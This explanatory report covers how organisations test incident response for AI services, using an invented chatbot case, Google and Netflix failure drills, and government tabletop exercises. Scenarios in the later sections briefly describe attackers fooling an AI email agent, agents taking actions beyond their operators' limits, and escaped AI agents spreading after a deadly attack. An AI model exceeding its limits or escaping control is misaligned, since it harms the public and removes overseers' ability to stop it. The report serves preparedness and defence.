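# Testing incident response for AI systems: monitoring, user reports, triage, rollback and evidence

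## What is tested, and how a test is scored

Incident response is the work an organisation does from the first sign that something has gone wrong until service is back and someone has written down what happened. Computer security teams have practised it for decades, mostly against attackers. Companies that run AI systems need it too, because a model can pass its safety evaluations and still cause harm once people use it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts in a way that could, and which needs an organised response. Teams test their response by staging all or part of an incident and timing what people do.

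An invented case shows what teams can rehearse. Brindle sells kitchen appliances and runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions, including questions about simple repairs. At 09:00 on a Tuesday, an engineer publishes a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to make the answers shorter. The answers get shorter, but about one in five repair answers no longer tells the customer to unplug the machine first. The dashboards show no problem, and response times improve slightly.

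At 09:35 a customer clicks the thumbs-down button, and the click goes into a database that nobody reads. At 10:40 another customer, who had asked about a microwave at 10:15, writes to the help desk. The agent there sees a safety problem and forwards the complaint to the microwave team, who look for a fault in the microwave. At 13:25 somebody finally asks to see the chat and declares an incident. Nobody is sure who may switch off part of the chatbot. The head of customer service takes charge at 14:05, an engineer disables repair answers at 14:12, and the last bad answer goes out at 14:20, in a conversation that was already open. The engineer had overwritten the old prompt, so it is not restored until 15:50, from a copy found in an email. At 16:30 someone copies the transcripts. Brindle deletes each conversation six hours after it ends to protect privacy, so every conversation that ended before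 10:30 is gone, including the one about the microwave.

Five functions had to work that day. Monitoring means automatically tracking what a system does, and Brindle tracked speed and errors but not content. User reporting gives people ways to raise an alarm. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, lists complaints alongside internal reports and vendor alerts as channels that a company should open in advance. Triage means deciding whether a signal is a real incident, how severe it is and who must handle it. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its model, prompt, settings or code. Evidence retention means keeping the necessary records, unaltered, for long enough to reconstruct events.

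A test covers ownership as well as the five areas above, and Brindle lost forty minutes for lack of it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-61 Revision 3, recommends a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and suggests a lead for each incident. The Coalition's example assigns roles for individual decisions. When a model has to come offline, an AI engineer does it, an incident commander is accountable, legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is informed. Even with a table this clear, if the engineer has to wait for legal advice, the team needs to find out in practice how long that takes at three in the morning. *AI incident response plans*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,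 lists questions for staff, including who can make the "no-go" decision and whether anyone has practised the policies.

### Why an ordinary plan falls short

Brindle might have a good security plan and still not use it. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US law, under which an incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates law or security policy. On Brindle's Tuesday, nobody broke in, no data leaked, and the chatbot never went down. The omission is not a flaw in the guide, which covers only cybersecurity, but a company that applies the definition to its chatbot will leave out failures like Brindle's. Microsoft, in a 2026 account of how its security staff respond to AI incidents, warns that when the categories do not fit the harm, triage defaults to "other" and useful information is lost.

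Definitions written for AI do not settle the matter either. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. If nobody at Brindle's end of the country touched a live capacitor that day, an agent using a harm-only definition would close the ticket. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to declare incidents by applying criteria set in advance. For an AI service, those criteria have to cover bad content, including content that has not yet hurt anyone. Organisations can do this within their existing incident response, and Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, likewise presents its framework as an extension of it.

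The more practical problem is that the service stays up while its answers go wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They reproduce a typical monitor, which raises a high-severity alarm when more than 4 percent of calls fail over an hour. At Brindle no call failed, so a monitor like that would not have raised an alarm. In 14.5 percent of the severe incidents they studied closely, the service returned a bad result without an error. Causes ranged from malfunctioning content filters to worn-out graphics processors that produced gibberish.

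People therefore detect many incidents themselves. Customers and engineers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents in the study, against 13.7 percent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of that gap reflects immaturity, since 45.9 percent of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the exact figures have probably changed since the data were collected. Even so, a company that tests only its monitors does not test how a large share of incidents are reported. Microsoft's staff resolved incidents raised by monitors faster than those reported by people, partly because the alarms often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Misrouting added less to the delay than one might expect, since staff had to reassign 14.3 percent of the incidents people reported and 9.3 percent of those monitors raised. Overall, the AI incidents took about 70 percent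 longer to mitigate than the others (1.12 units of time against 0.65; the company withheld the real hours).

A fix is harder to confirm in a language model than in ordinary software. In ordinary software the same input gives the same bad output, so a clean run after the patch is good evidence that the fault is fixed. A language model may answer the same question differently each time. At Brindle the warning was missing from one answer in five, so an engineer who asks one test question after a failed fix has an 80 percent chance of seeing a good answer. Getting the chance of missing a failed fix below 5 percent takes fourteen clean answers in a row, since 0.8 to the fourteenth power is about 0.044. For a fault that appears once in 200 answers, it takes about 600 clean answers. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble what customers ask, which is often the weak point.

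Microsoft fixes AI incidents in stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access. Over the next day, they use automation to look for related cases by the thousand, and widen the blocks. Changes to the model or its classifiers come later. After each stage, staff keep testing and monitoring under varied conditions for a watch period. An exercise that ends as soon as someone reports a fix does not test the watch period.

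Microsoft's account describes how the usual privacy defaults of minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs leave less evidence of what a user saw and what data the model touched. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to store the prompt, the model version, any tools the model called, an identifier that links the records of a session, and the raw output, which they cannot count on regenerating later. But keeping everything indefinitely puts users' privacy at risk, and Sidhu and colleagues raise this concern even where a company replaces names with codes. One option is a switch that suspends deletion as soon as someone declares an incident. Brindle's first affected transcripts were due to be deleted at 15:00, so using such a switch at 13:25 would have saved them all.

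The guidance conflicts on when to contain an incident. Microsoft puts containment, the steps that stop further harm, before investigation. The Coalition lists forensic copies before containment, because a reset can wipe the memory or settings that investigators need. The conflict hardly matters for a system prompt and a settings file, which take seconds to copy, but copying a model's weights or a large database could take hours while the harm continues. A team therefore needs to have timed the copy before it can sensibly choose an order.

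### The kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people sit in a room and talk through their roles, without touching any equipment, while a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. This description comes from *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which is old but still the guide that NIST points to. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used two tabletop exercises to refine its playbook for AI security incidents. In a functional exercise, staff do their actual jobs in a simulated setting, which for Brindle might be a copy of the chatbot with colleagues playing the customers. In a live drill, someone introduces a real fault or carries out a real action, such as a rollback, under controlled conditions, as Google and Netflix have done with their own services.

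Terms vary between sources. Grance and colleagues reserve "test" for measurements on systems, such as cutting the power to a component to see what happens, and "exercise" for rehearsing plans. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's doctrine for emergency exercises, defines a "drill" as any supervised activity that checks a single function.

The test formats differ in which problems they can find, and this matters more than their names. A tabletop exercise would very likely have exposed Brindle's confusion over who may switch off the repair answers, because two people would have named each other when the facilitator asked. It would probably not have exposed the overwritten prompt. The engineer would have said that rollback takes five minutes, and everyone, including the engineer, would have believed it. Someone has to try restoring the old version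 to discover that it no longer exists. This matters because rollback is a common remedy. It resolved 15.2 percent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, twice the share that engineers resolved by writing new code.

Exercises also differ in whether participants know about them beforehand. Announcing an exercise is safer and probably right for a first attempt, but an announced exercise cannot measure detection because participants will be watching for the fault. To test detection, the organisers have to keep the exercise secret. The easiest way is to use a seeded test case, which is a harmless planted input or report. For example, a colleague posing as a customer sends the help desk a complaint about the chatbot's advice, and the organisers see how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. This puts no customer at risk and requires no change to the chatbot.

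The Coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with varied scenarios, plus technical drills in which teams test containment, check recovery and measure response times. When Grance and colleagues wrote, US federal agencies had to exercise or test their incident response at least once a year. The doctrine for emergency exercises favours a series of increasingly difficult exercises, each building on the one before. For an AI service, a team could run a tabletop exercise, fix the ownership table, and only then try a live rollback.

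### The parts of an exercise

A test starts from an objective, which needs a time limit to be usable. An objective such as "Improve our handling of AI incidents" gives testers nothing to time. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* gives the example of a city whose staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. Brindle's objective might require the help desk, within 30 minutes of a customer reporting dangerous advice, to get the report to someone authorized to disable repair answers.

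The scenario is the simulated course of events. Participants learn of it through injects, which are pieces of simulated news such as an alert, a complaint or a call from a journalist. Controllers deliver these from a timed list that gives the sender, recipient, message and expected response for each inject. If the participants miss something vital, the controllers can send a contingency inject so that the rest of the exercise still happens, but the miss must still count against the score. If Brindle had rehearsed its Tuesday incident, a controller might have told the microwave team at noon to look at the chat. The record should then show that triage failed, not that it took until noon.

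Observers watch the drill and record times. (The US doctrine calls them evaluators and uses "observer" for visitors.) They need a copy of the plan and preferably have no part in running the service. The stopping rule states when the controllers end the drill early. In the emergency doctrine, the usual reason is a real emergency that needs the same people. In a live drill on a chatbot, the controllers must at least also stop and restore the normal version if a real customer receives a harmful answer. Someone must have the authority to do that without consulting others, or the drill will reproduce the fault it was meant to find.

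The exercise ends with an after-action report that records what worked, what didn't, and who will fix it by when. Under the doctrine, participants meet for a first discussion right after the exercise, while they still remember why they acted as they did. For real incidents, the Coalition suggests a review within one to two weeks, focused on systems rather than blame. There is no obvious reason to wait longer after an exercise.

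### Scoring by timestamps

Seven timestamps are enough to score most exercises. The table lists them for the events at Brindle on Tuesday and for a repeat a year later, both of which are invented. By the time of the repeat, the company has bought a monitor that checks the content of answers and has decided who is in charge.

| Timestamp | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 09:00 | 09:00 |
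| First recognised signal | 10:40 | 09:10 |
| Incident declared | 13:25 | 09:20 |
| Owner named | 14:05 | 09:25 |
| Harm contained | 14:20 | 14:20 |
| Service restored | 15:50 | 14:20 |
| Evidence secured | 16:30, in part | 09:30 |

Time to detect runs from the start of the fault to the first recognised signal, and time to contain runs from that signal to the end of further harm. In the first year, detection took 100 minutes and containment took 220, so the harm lasted 320 minutes. In the second year, detection took 10 minutes but containment took 310, so the total was again 320 minutes.

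The company fixed detection, triage and ownership during the year, but something else broke, so a director who sees only the total will conclude that the year's work and the new monitor achieved nothing. Suppose the switch for repair answers no longer works and the owner will not take down the whole chatbot. Containment then has to wait until engineers have spent five hours rebuilding the old prompt, so it happens at the same time as restoration. The company needed a content monitor and a better route out of the help desk after the first year, and it needs a working switch and a saved copy of the prompt after the second. Even splitting the total into two figures is too coarse to identify these fixes. In the first year, 165 of the 220 minutes went on triage, 40 on finding an owner and only 15 on stopping the harm, and an engineer told to "speed up containment" would have worked on those last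 15 minutes.

The total does not include evidence. Suppose customers ask 60 repair questions an hour, and 12 of the answers lack the warning. Over 320 minutes, 64 customers receive such an answer in either year. In the second year Brindle suspends deletion at 09:30, so it can find all 64 and write to them. In the first year it has lost the transcripts of about 18.

Some timestamps need a rule before the exercise starts. The thumbs-down click at 09:35 was a signal, but nobody recognised it as one. An observer who counted it would cut the time to detect to 35 minutes and move the other 65 into containment, making the monitoring look better and the responders look slower than they were. Harm ends with the last bad output, which at Brindle came eight minutes after the click meant to stop them. The "service restored" time is provisional until the watch period is over. The start of the fault is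 the easiest time to record in a rehearsal, because the controllers cause the fault. In a real incident, investigators have to work it out afterwards. If the logs are gone, they may never be able to, and the company then cannot state its time to detect for that incident.

A monitor can also achieve a fast time to detect by going off constantly. In Chen and colleagues' data, 11.0 percent of monitor-raised AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 3.8 percent in other services, and each one took engineers away from real faults. Microsoft advises responders that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. That seems right for a help-desk agent with one odd complaint, but much less so for an automatic monitor that checks every answer. The score should therefore include the number of false alarms in an ordinary week as well as the time to detect.

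A single run also tests the response under only one set of conditions. Brindle's test began at nine on a Tuesday morning, with everybody at their desks. The same seeded complaint, sent at three on a Sunday morning, might go unopened until Monday, and checking this would take almost no effort.

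## Google's disaster drills and Netflix's deliberate failures

Google and Netflix deliberately cause failures in their own running services to test how well they cope. Google mostly tests how its staff respond, while Netflix focuses mostly on its software. Both have published enough detail for an AI company to copy their methods.

### Disaster Recovery Testing at Google

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to the O'Reilly book chapter *Google DiRT*. They had noticed that emergencies are much easier to analyse when they aren't real. The first exercises were role-play. By 2012, when Google described the programme in *Weathering the Unexpected*, DiRT was an annual event that lasted several days and involved hundreds of staff. Google had started small, asking the major user-facing teams for tests that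 would cause no disruption. Some of those tests taught little, but they got teams taking part, and later rounds added departments such as finance and human resources.

Google's teams write tests for their own services, while a central technical team designs the major tests and reviews the rest. In Catchpoint's *Chaos Engineering* (2017), a panel discussion, John Welsh of Google said that whoever runs a test has to document its goal, risk, impact and mitigations, so that reviewers can weigh the disruption against what Google might learn. Interrupting 30,000 people for an hour needs a very good reason. Every test also needs a plan for undoing it. A team can exempt a service it already knows would not survive, but the service then counts as having failed. Teams can't exempt a service because they expect it to pass. Kripa Krishnan, who managed Google's disaster drills (DiRT), said in Claburn's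 *Google Vs. Zombies* (2013) that hardly any applications still needed an exemption.

During the event, a command centre follows every test and can undo any of them. Google engineer Brian Haney (2015), in *Failure Is Not an Option*, lists the rules: real emergencies come first, staff label their messages clearly, and no test affects users outside the company. Tests have nonetheless caused accidental outages and cost Google revenue. According to Treynor (2020), in *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, Google takes down only capacity that users do not need at that hour, and ends the test before demand returns if engineers cannot find the fix quickly.

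In one early exercise, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near its headquarters and disconnecting the Mountain View campus. Some teams had moved their services from the data centre to their own workstations, which nobody could reach. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over on-call duty, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system that the exercise had knocked out. The system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site, but it was useless because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change the list of approvers. An AI company has the same weakness if everyone allowed to withdraw a model works in one office.

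In Google's first disaster exercise, only one person found the plan and dialled in to the emergency phone call. In the next, more than 100 people dialled in, but the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre had to buy diesel without its usual approvers. Google had a written process for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

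The most instructive failure is probably a test that engineers could not roll back as planned. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how they blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find services with hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google lost access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to roll back the change, but the rollback failed. They restored access within the hour by another method, which they had tried before. Reviewers had examined the test thoroughly, but nobody had tried the rollback procedure in a test environment. Google now requires such a trial before large tests.

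All of these faults made something stop working. Krishnan also described a test for less obvious faults, in which someone introduces corrupt data into a system and the team measures how long people take to find it. This is closer to Brindle's incident on Tuesday, when the chatbot never went down.

### Wheel of Misfortune

Google's engineers also rehearse without breaking anything, in a tabletop exercise called Wheel of Misfortune. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how a game master prepares a scenario, often from a real outage, and picks two colleagues to be on call. They receive a simulated alert and say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. If they ask another team for help, the game master plays that team. A session lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and some teams hold one every week.

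*Wheel of Misfortune*, a planning template, has the game master keep the scenario where players cannot read it. It also assigns a scribe to note decisions and their times, and it ends with a table listing repairs, their owners and whether to test again. The format suits a small company because it takes only an hour and a meeting room.

In a chatbot drill, the game master has to prepare conversations as well as graphs. At Brindle, the players might get a normal dashboard and one complaint about a microwave. The scribe would record how long it took anyone to ask to see the chat.

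### Chaos engineering at Netflix

In 2010, Netflix created Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down parts of its cloud service (InfoQ, 2025). The company later developed this into chaos engineering, the practice of running controlled experiments on a live system to see whether it withstands failures.

The experiment begins with a definition of normal behaviour. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) write that "works properly" is too vague to build an experiment on, so Netflix counts how many users start a video each second. This number follows a predictable daily pattern and drops when people cannot watch.

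Engineers next form a hypothesis. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Netflix's bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching. Engineers believe that people can still start videos if this service fails. To test this, software randomly picks 1 percent of users and makes all their requests to the service fail. It picks another 1 percent as a control group, whose requests work normally. If the main cluster has 180 servers, each group gets its own two, so that the groups differ only in the fault. Engineers then compare how many videos each group starts.

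The software stops the experiment early if the group with the fault suffers too much. Netflix's main monitoring data is typically five minutes old, so the team built a separate count that updates every second. Experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are at work. Together they may affect at most 5 percent of traffic in any region.

The experiments uncovered timeouts that engineers had set wrongly and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. They also gave engineers false confidence at least once. One service passed a test in which it returned errors, but Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory other services use to find them. The test had shown only that Netflix could handle the errors it had injected.

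A Netflix experiment can succeed without anyone doing anything, so on its own it tests little of incident response. Bruce Wong's teams at Twilio, a communications company, also tested detection by causing failures in new products before launch and checking whether the monitors and alerts caught them. An AI company could likewise add a second hypothesis to each experiment, such as that a monitor raises an alarm within ten minutes and the engineer on call finds the cause within thirty.

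### Faults to introduce in an AI service

The simplest fault to introduce is a wrong model version. An engineer connects a test copy of the chatbot to last year's model, and observers see whether anyone notices. The engineer can also switch off a safety filter for test accounts and send questions that it should block. On a dashboard, a broken filter can look the same as one with nothing to block, so this tests whether anyone would question a count of zero. Many chatbots retrieve documents to answer each question, so another test is to swap a repair manual for its previous edition. The chatbot will answer as fluently as before, but its advice may be out of date.

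The last of these faults is a failing tool. Tools are programs that a model can call, for instance to look up an order, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling them. Recent research has concentrated on tool failures. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) offers adjustable sets of faults that include timeouts and stale data. It compares itself with six earlier benchmarks, five with no fault injection and one with partial fault injection.

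*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests recovery methods against seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed output, outdated context and contradictory evidence. It varies the chance of a fault at each eligible step from zero to 50 percent. Even a low fault rate can be severe for an agent on a long task. If faults are independent, a 10 percent chance per step gives a five-step task a 41 percent chance of at least one fault, and a 30 percent chance gives it 83 percent. Every recovery method faces the same schedule of faults, which makes the comparison fair in much the way that Netflix's control group does. A separate test replaces a correct tool result with one that is plausible but wrong. This fault produces no error message, so it is the best model for an incident like Brindle's.

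Other experiments test a model's connections to tools and other agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, bad timing and broken formats into tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It concludes that scale does not make models fault-tolerant, so a company should repeat its drills after moving to a larger model. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examines faults in the messages that agents send each other, including failures that raise no error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) finds that recovery also depends on how an error reaches the agent, so a drill should copy both the error and the form in which the real tool reports it.

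These experiments measure how the agent handles faults. To test incident response, a company could introduce the same faults, select the runs in which the agent failed to handle them, and measure how long its monitors and staff took to notice.

### What counts as normal for a chatbot

Netflix's method needs a number that changes when something is wrong, and an open-ended chatbot has no obvious one. Answers per second, for example, stayed normal throughout Brindle's Tuesday incident. Comparing the wording of answers doesn't help much either, because two good answers to the same question can differ in every sentence.

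Fixed test questions solve part of this problem. Each question comes with a written criterion, such as "the answer tells the customer to unplug the machine first", and normal behaviour is measured as the share of answers that pass. With Brindle's fault, about 20 answers in 100 would fail. This method catches only the faults that somebody thought of when writing the questions, so it will miss a chatbot that gives sound repair advice but has started inventing refund rules.

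The company can also have people or another model grade a sample of real conversations. Graders make mistakes, but a control group largely corrects for this because the same grader marks both groups. Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of bad answers and wrongly fails 3 percent of good ones. It then fails 3 percent of answers in the control group and about 20 percent in the group with Brindle's fault. Grading about 50 answers per group gives an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the fault spoils only one answer in 200, the rates are 3.0 and 3.4 percent, and the same test requires about 26,000 answers per group. Sampling can therefore replace Netflix's measure when a fault is common, but for rare faults a company has to rely on targeted questions and complaints.

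A grader like this is also a poor trigger for stopping an experiment automatically. It has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 100 good answers, so a rule to stop at the first failed grade would end almost every healthy experiment. Netflix's error counts were also so noisy that the team had to raise the threshold for stopping substantially. With a chatbot, a higher threshold could expose more people to harmful answers before the experiment stops. Having a person check each failed grade immediately would be safer.

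Small services have too little traffic to copy the 1 percent groups. Brindle's customers ask 60 repair questions an hour, so a 1 percent group would ask about one every 100 minutes and wait more than eight hours, on average, for its first bad answer. Google once had the same problem when it simulated lost network data at a quiet time of day and nobody noticed.

### Drills that touch real users

Casey Rosenthal of Netflix said on the 2017 panel that the company never runs an experiment it expects to hurt customers. If engineers already know about a weakness, they can fix it without running an experiment to demonstrate it. Some experiments hurt customers unexpectedly, but Rosenthal argued that preventing larger outages benefits customers far more than the experiments inconvenience them. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which sets out the method, also allows some short-term harm but requires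 engineers to contain it. Even careful people can misjudge how much harm a test will do. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* points out that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps.

Rosenthal's defence is convincing for streaming, where a viewer who loses their place in a film is annoyed for a minute and gets a more reliable service afterwards. The defence does not work for a Brindle customer who gets an electric shock from a microwave, because improving the chatbot later will not undo the injury. The customer also could not decline, since nobody had told them about the experiment. An engineer who deliberately removes a safety warning has to expect some dangerous answers, so Netflix's own rule would forbid the test on real customers.

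Brindle could still reasonably make the chatbot unavailable to a few real customers if they can easily reach a person instead. For faults that change the content of answers, it can send copies of real questions to a faulty version of the chatbot while customers see only the normal version's replies. The monitors have to treat the hidden answers as live, or the drill will not test the monitors. The faulty version also needs harmless stand-ins for any tools, because otherwise both versions might issue the same customer a refund. The organisers have to write the user complaints themselves, since customers never see the faulty answers, so this arrangement cannot test user reporting.

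## The US government's AI tabletop exercises of 2024

In 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises in which it invited companies to talk through an AI incident. It ran them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry. The US government does not run the commercial AI systems it worries about, so it could not rehearse by breaking them, as Google and Netflix can with their own services.

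The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts took part, from AI companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, from security firms, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), international government offices also sent people.

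CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time but later posted it online. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) outlines the scenario, in which an organisation defends its email with an AI agent that it customised itself. Hackers get past the agent, and the participants work through the consequences in three modules.

The scenario is hard because the system that fails is also the one that should raise the alarm. Email keeps arriving, and a fooled agent will probably report that everything is safe, so the first recognised signal has to come from elsewhere, such as an employee who finds a message odd or another company that has received the same message.

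*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the four objectives CISA set for the series. Two concern information sharing: identifying opportunities for it when an incident involves an AI system, and identifying what government, industry and international participants each need. The other two are to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and to find weaknesses in response plans. None of the objectives includes a time limit, so observers could not have scored the exercise against them using times in minutes, as Brindle's observers could.

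A company that wants to reuse the scenario can add its own times. Suppose Brindle has such an agent on its own email. In an invented set of injects, an accounts clerk asks at 09:00 why a supplier's invoice has new bank details. At 09:20 the agent's log shows that it rated the message safe. At 09:50 another supplier complains of a similar invoice, sent from a Brindle address. At 10:30 the provider of the underlying model asks for the agent's prompt and transcripts.

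Each inject requires someone to make a decision. Participants have to settle who may switch off the agent, what protects the email in the meantime, and who warns the other suppliers. The request at 10:30 is the most likely to reveal that nobody has been assigned a decision. The transcripts contain employees' private email, so the security team will want a lawyer's approval, and the lawyer may never have heard of the agent.

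Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later in 2024 at its San Francisco headquarters. Scale AI said more than 90 experts took part, including people from the financial sector. CISA used the exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. This is a good use of a tabletop exercise because if two companies read an instruction differently, CISA can rewrite it before anyone relies on it.

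### The playbook and its definition of an incident

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It covers how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA said that about 150 specialists had shaped it through the two exercises. The announcement does not identify any passage that the exercises changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much they contributed.

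Joseph Lucas, an early supporter of the JCDC's AI work, praised the first exercise but doubted that "information sharing" was a precise enough problem to solve. In *Thoughts*, he pointed out that a group like the JCDC can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. Companies may already have channels for sharing but stay silent because they think speaking up is too risky. A tabletop exercise is unlikely to reveal this, because disclosing an imaginary breach carries no risk for a company.

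The playbook applies the usual security definition of an incident to AI systems, other systems that they enable or create, and the information they hold. It covers only events that endanger these "without lawful authority". The email scenario fits this definition, but Brindle's Tuesday failure does not, because the engineer who published the faulty prompt was authorized to change it.

Exercises that simulate only attacks could exclude most AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, examined 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 percent involved no attacker. The incidents all came from public media, and companies may hide successful attacks, so the true share without an attacker could well be lower. The collection also predates today's chatbots and agents. Even so, a company that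 rehearses only attacks leaves out a large part of what goes wrong.

### Federal work since the playbook

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. Its announcement is now marked as archived, which means the page may be out of date but doesn't mean CISA has withdrawn the playbook. NIST staff were still using the playbook's definition in May 2026. As of September 2025, CISA's page on the exercises listed only the two from 2024 and offered only the first scenario.

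NIST has since begun to address the incidents that the definition leaves out. In its AI Action Plan, the government told NIST to work with industry on including AI in incident response standards. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed a second category for harm from using an AI system or from its malfunctions. Their examples include invented facts and chatbots that encourage users' delusions. They planned separate guidance for each category and suggested that the second might focus on national security and public safety. It is unclear whether the second category would include a missing warning about a microwave.

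NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This is almost the reverse of the playbook's definition, under which an incident involves someone acting without authority. The practices include preparing staff to respond, validating monitors, retaining evidence and shutting down unwanted activity, so they cover more of the response than the playbook does.

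CISA helped to write those practices, but its wider role is uncertain. In October 2026, Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that the agency was absent from the government's latest AI security project. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA had brought such operators to the second exercise.

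Officials still hold tabletop exercises that involve AI, though these are not always about AI incidents. In July 2026, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan, as DiMolfetta reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Responding to another country calls for different decisions from those a company makes when its own model fails.

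### Other tabletop designs

AI companies run their own exercises, and three other organisations have published exercise designs for different participants. In-Q-Tel's exercise takes only 60 minutes. Participants play the people responsible for a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players must decide what to do with the tool, which may be wrong but is needed immediately.

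Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before launch. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what happens to the system in the meantime. For the video tool, the plan might be to keep it on but require a human examiner to confirm each result. In-Q-Tel's list of topics for a response policy also includes who makes decisions, how staff reproduce an incident, and who has custody of the affected data. A facilitator could easily turn that list into questions.

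At a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran an exercise in which an AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Participants played government bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about the laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, and had to decide what to believe and how forcefully to respond. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The report names only governmental roles, so the exercise probably revealed little about how the laboratory's own staff would respond.

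RAND, a US policy research organisation, has run the most systematic series of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players acting as senior officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

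The players' advice depended on what they thought had caused the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to act against China, but if an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's help to contain it. They saw no way to do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In every run, they wanted to shut down the systems at risk but doubted that the government could do so.

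Unlike CISA's format, repeating the scenario helps distinguish a missing plan from a group that had the wrong people in it. If four groups all fail to name anyone who can order a shutdown, the plan is probably missing. However, the players were not a cross-section of government, since 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the scenario changed slightly between runs.

The three exercises test neither monitoring nor user reporting, because a facilitator tells the players that something is wrong. They do test triage, although in RAND's exercise this mostly means working out who is to blame. Players don't roll anything back, and although they discuss keeping evidence, for instance when RAND's players wanted to capture copies of the rogue agents to study, they don't have to find or preserve a record.

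### Whether exercises improve later performance

The best evidence on simulation training comes from medicine, where researchers can measure what people do after training. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of training with equipment such as mannequins and virtual reality. Compared with no training, the training raised knowledge by 1.2 standard deviations, which puts the average trainee above about 88 percent of untrained people. The effect on patients was 0.5 standard deviations, which puts the average trainee's patient results above those of about 69 percent of untrained people.

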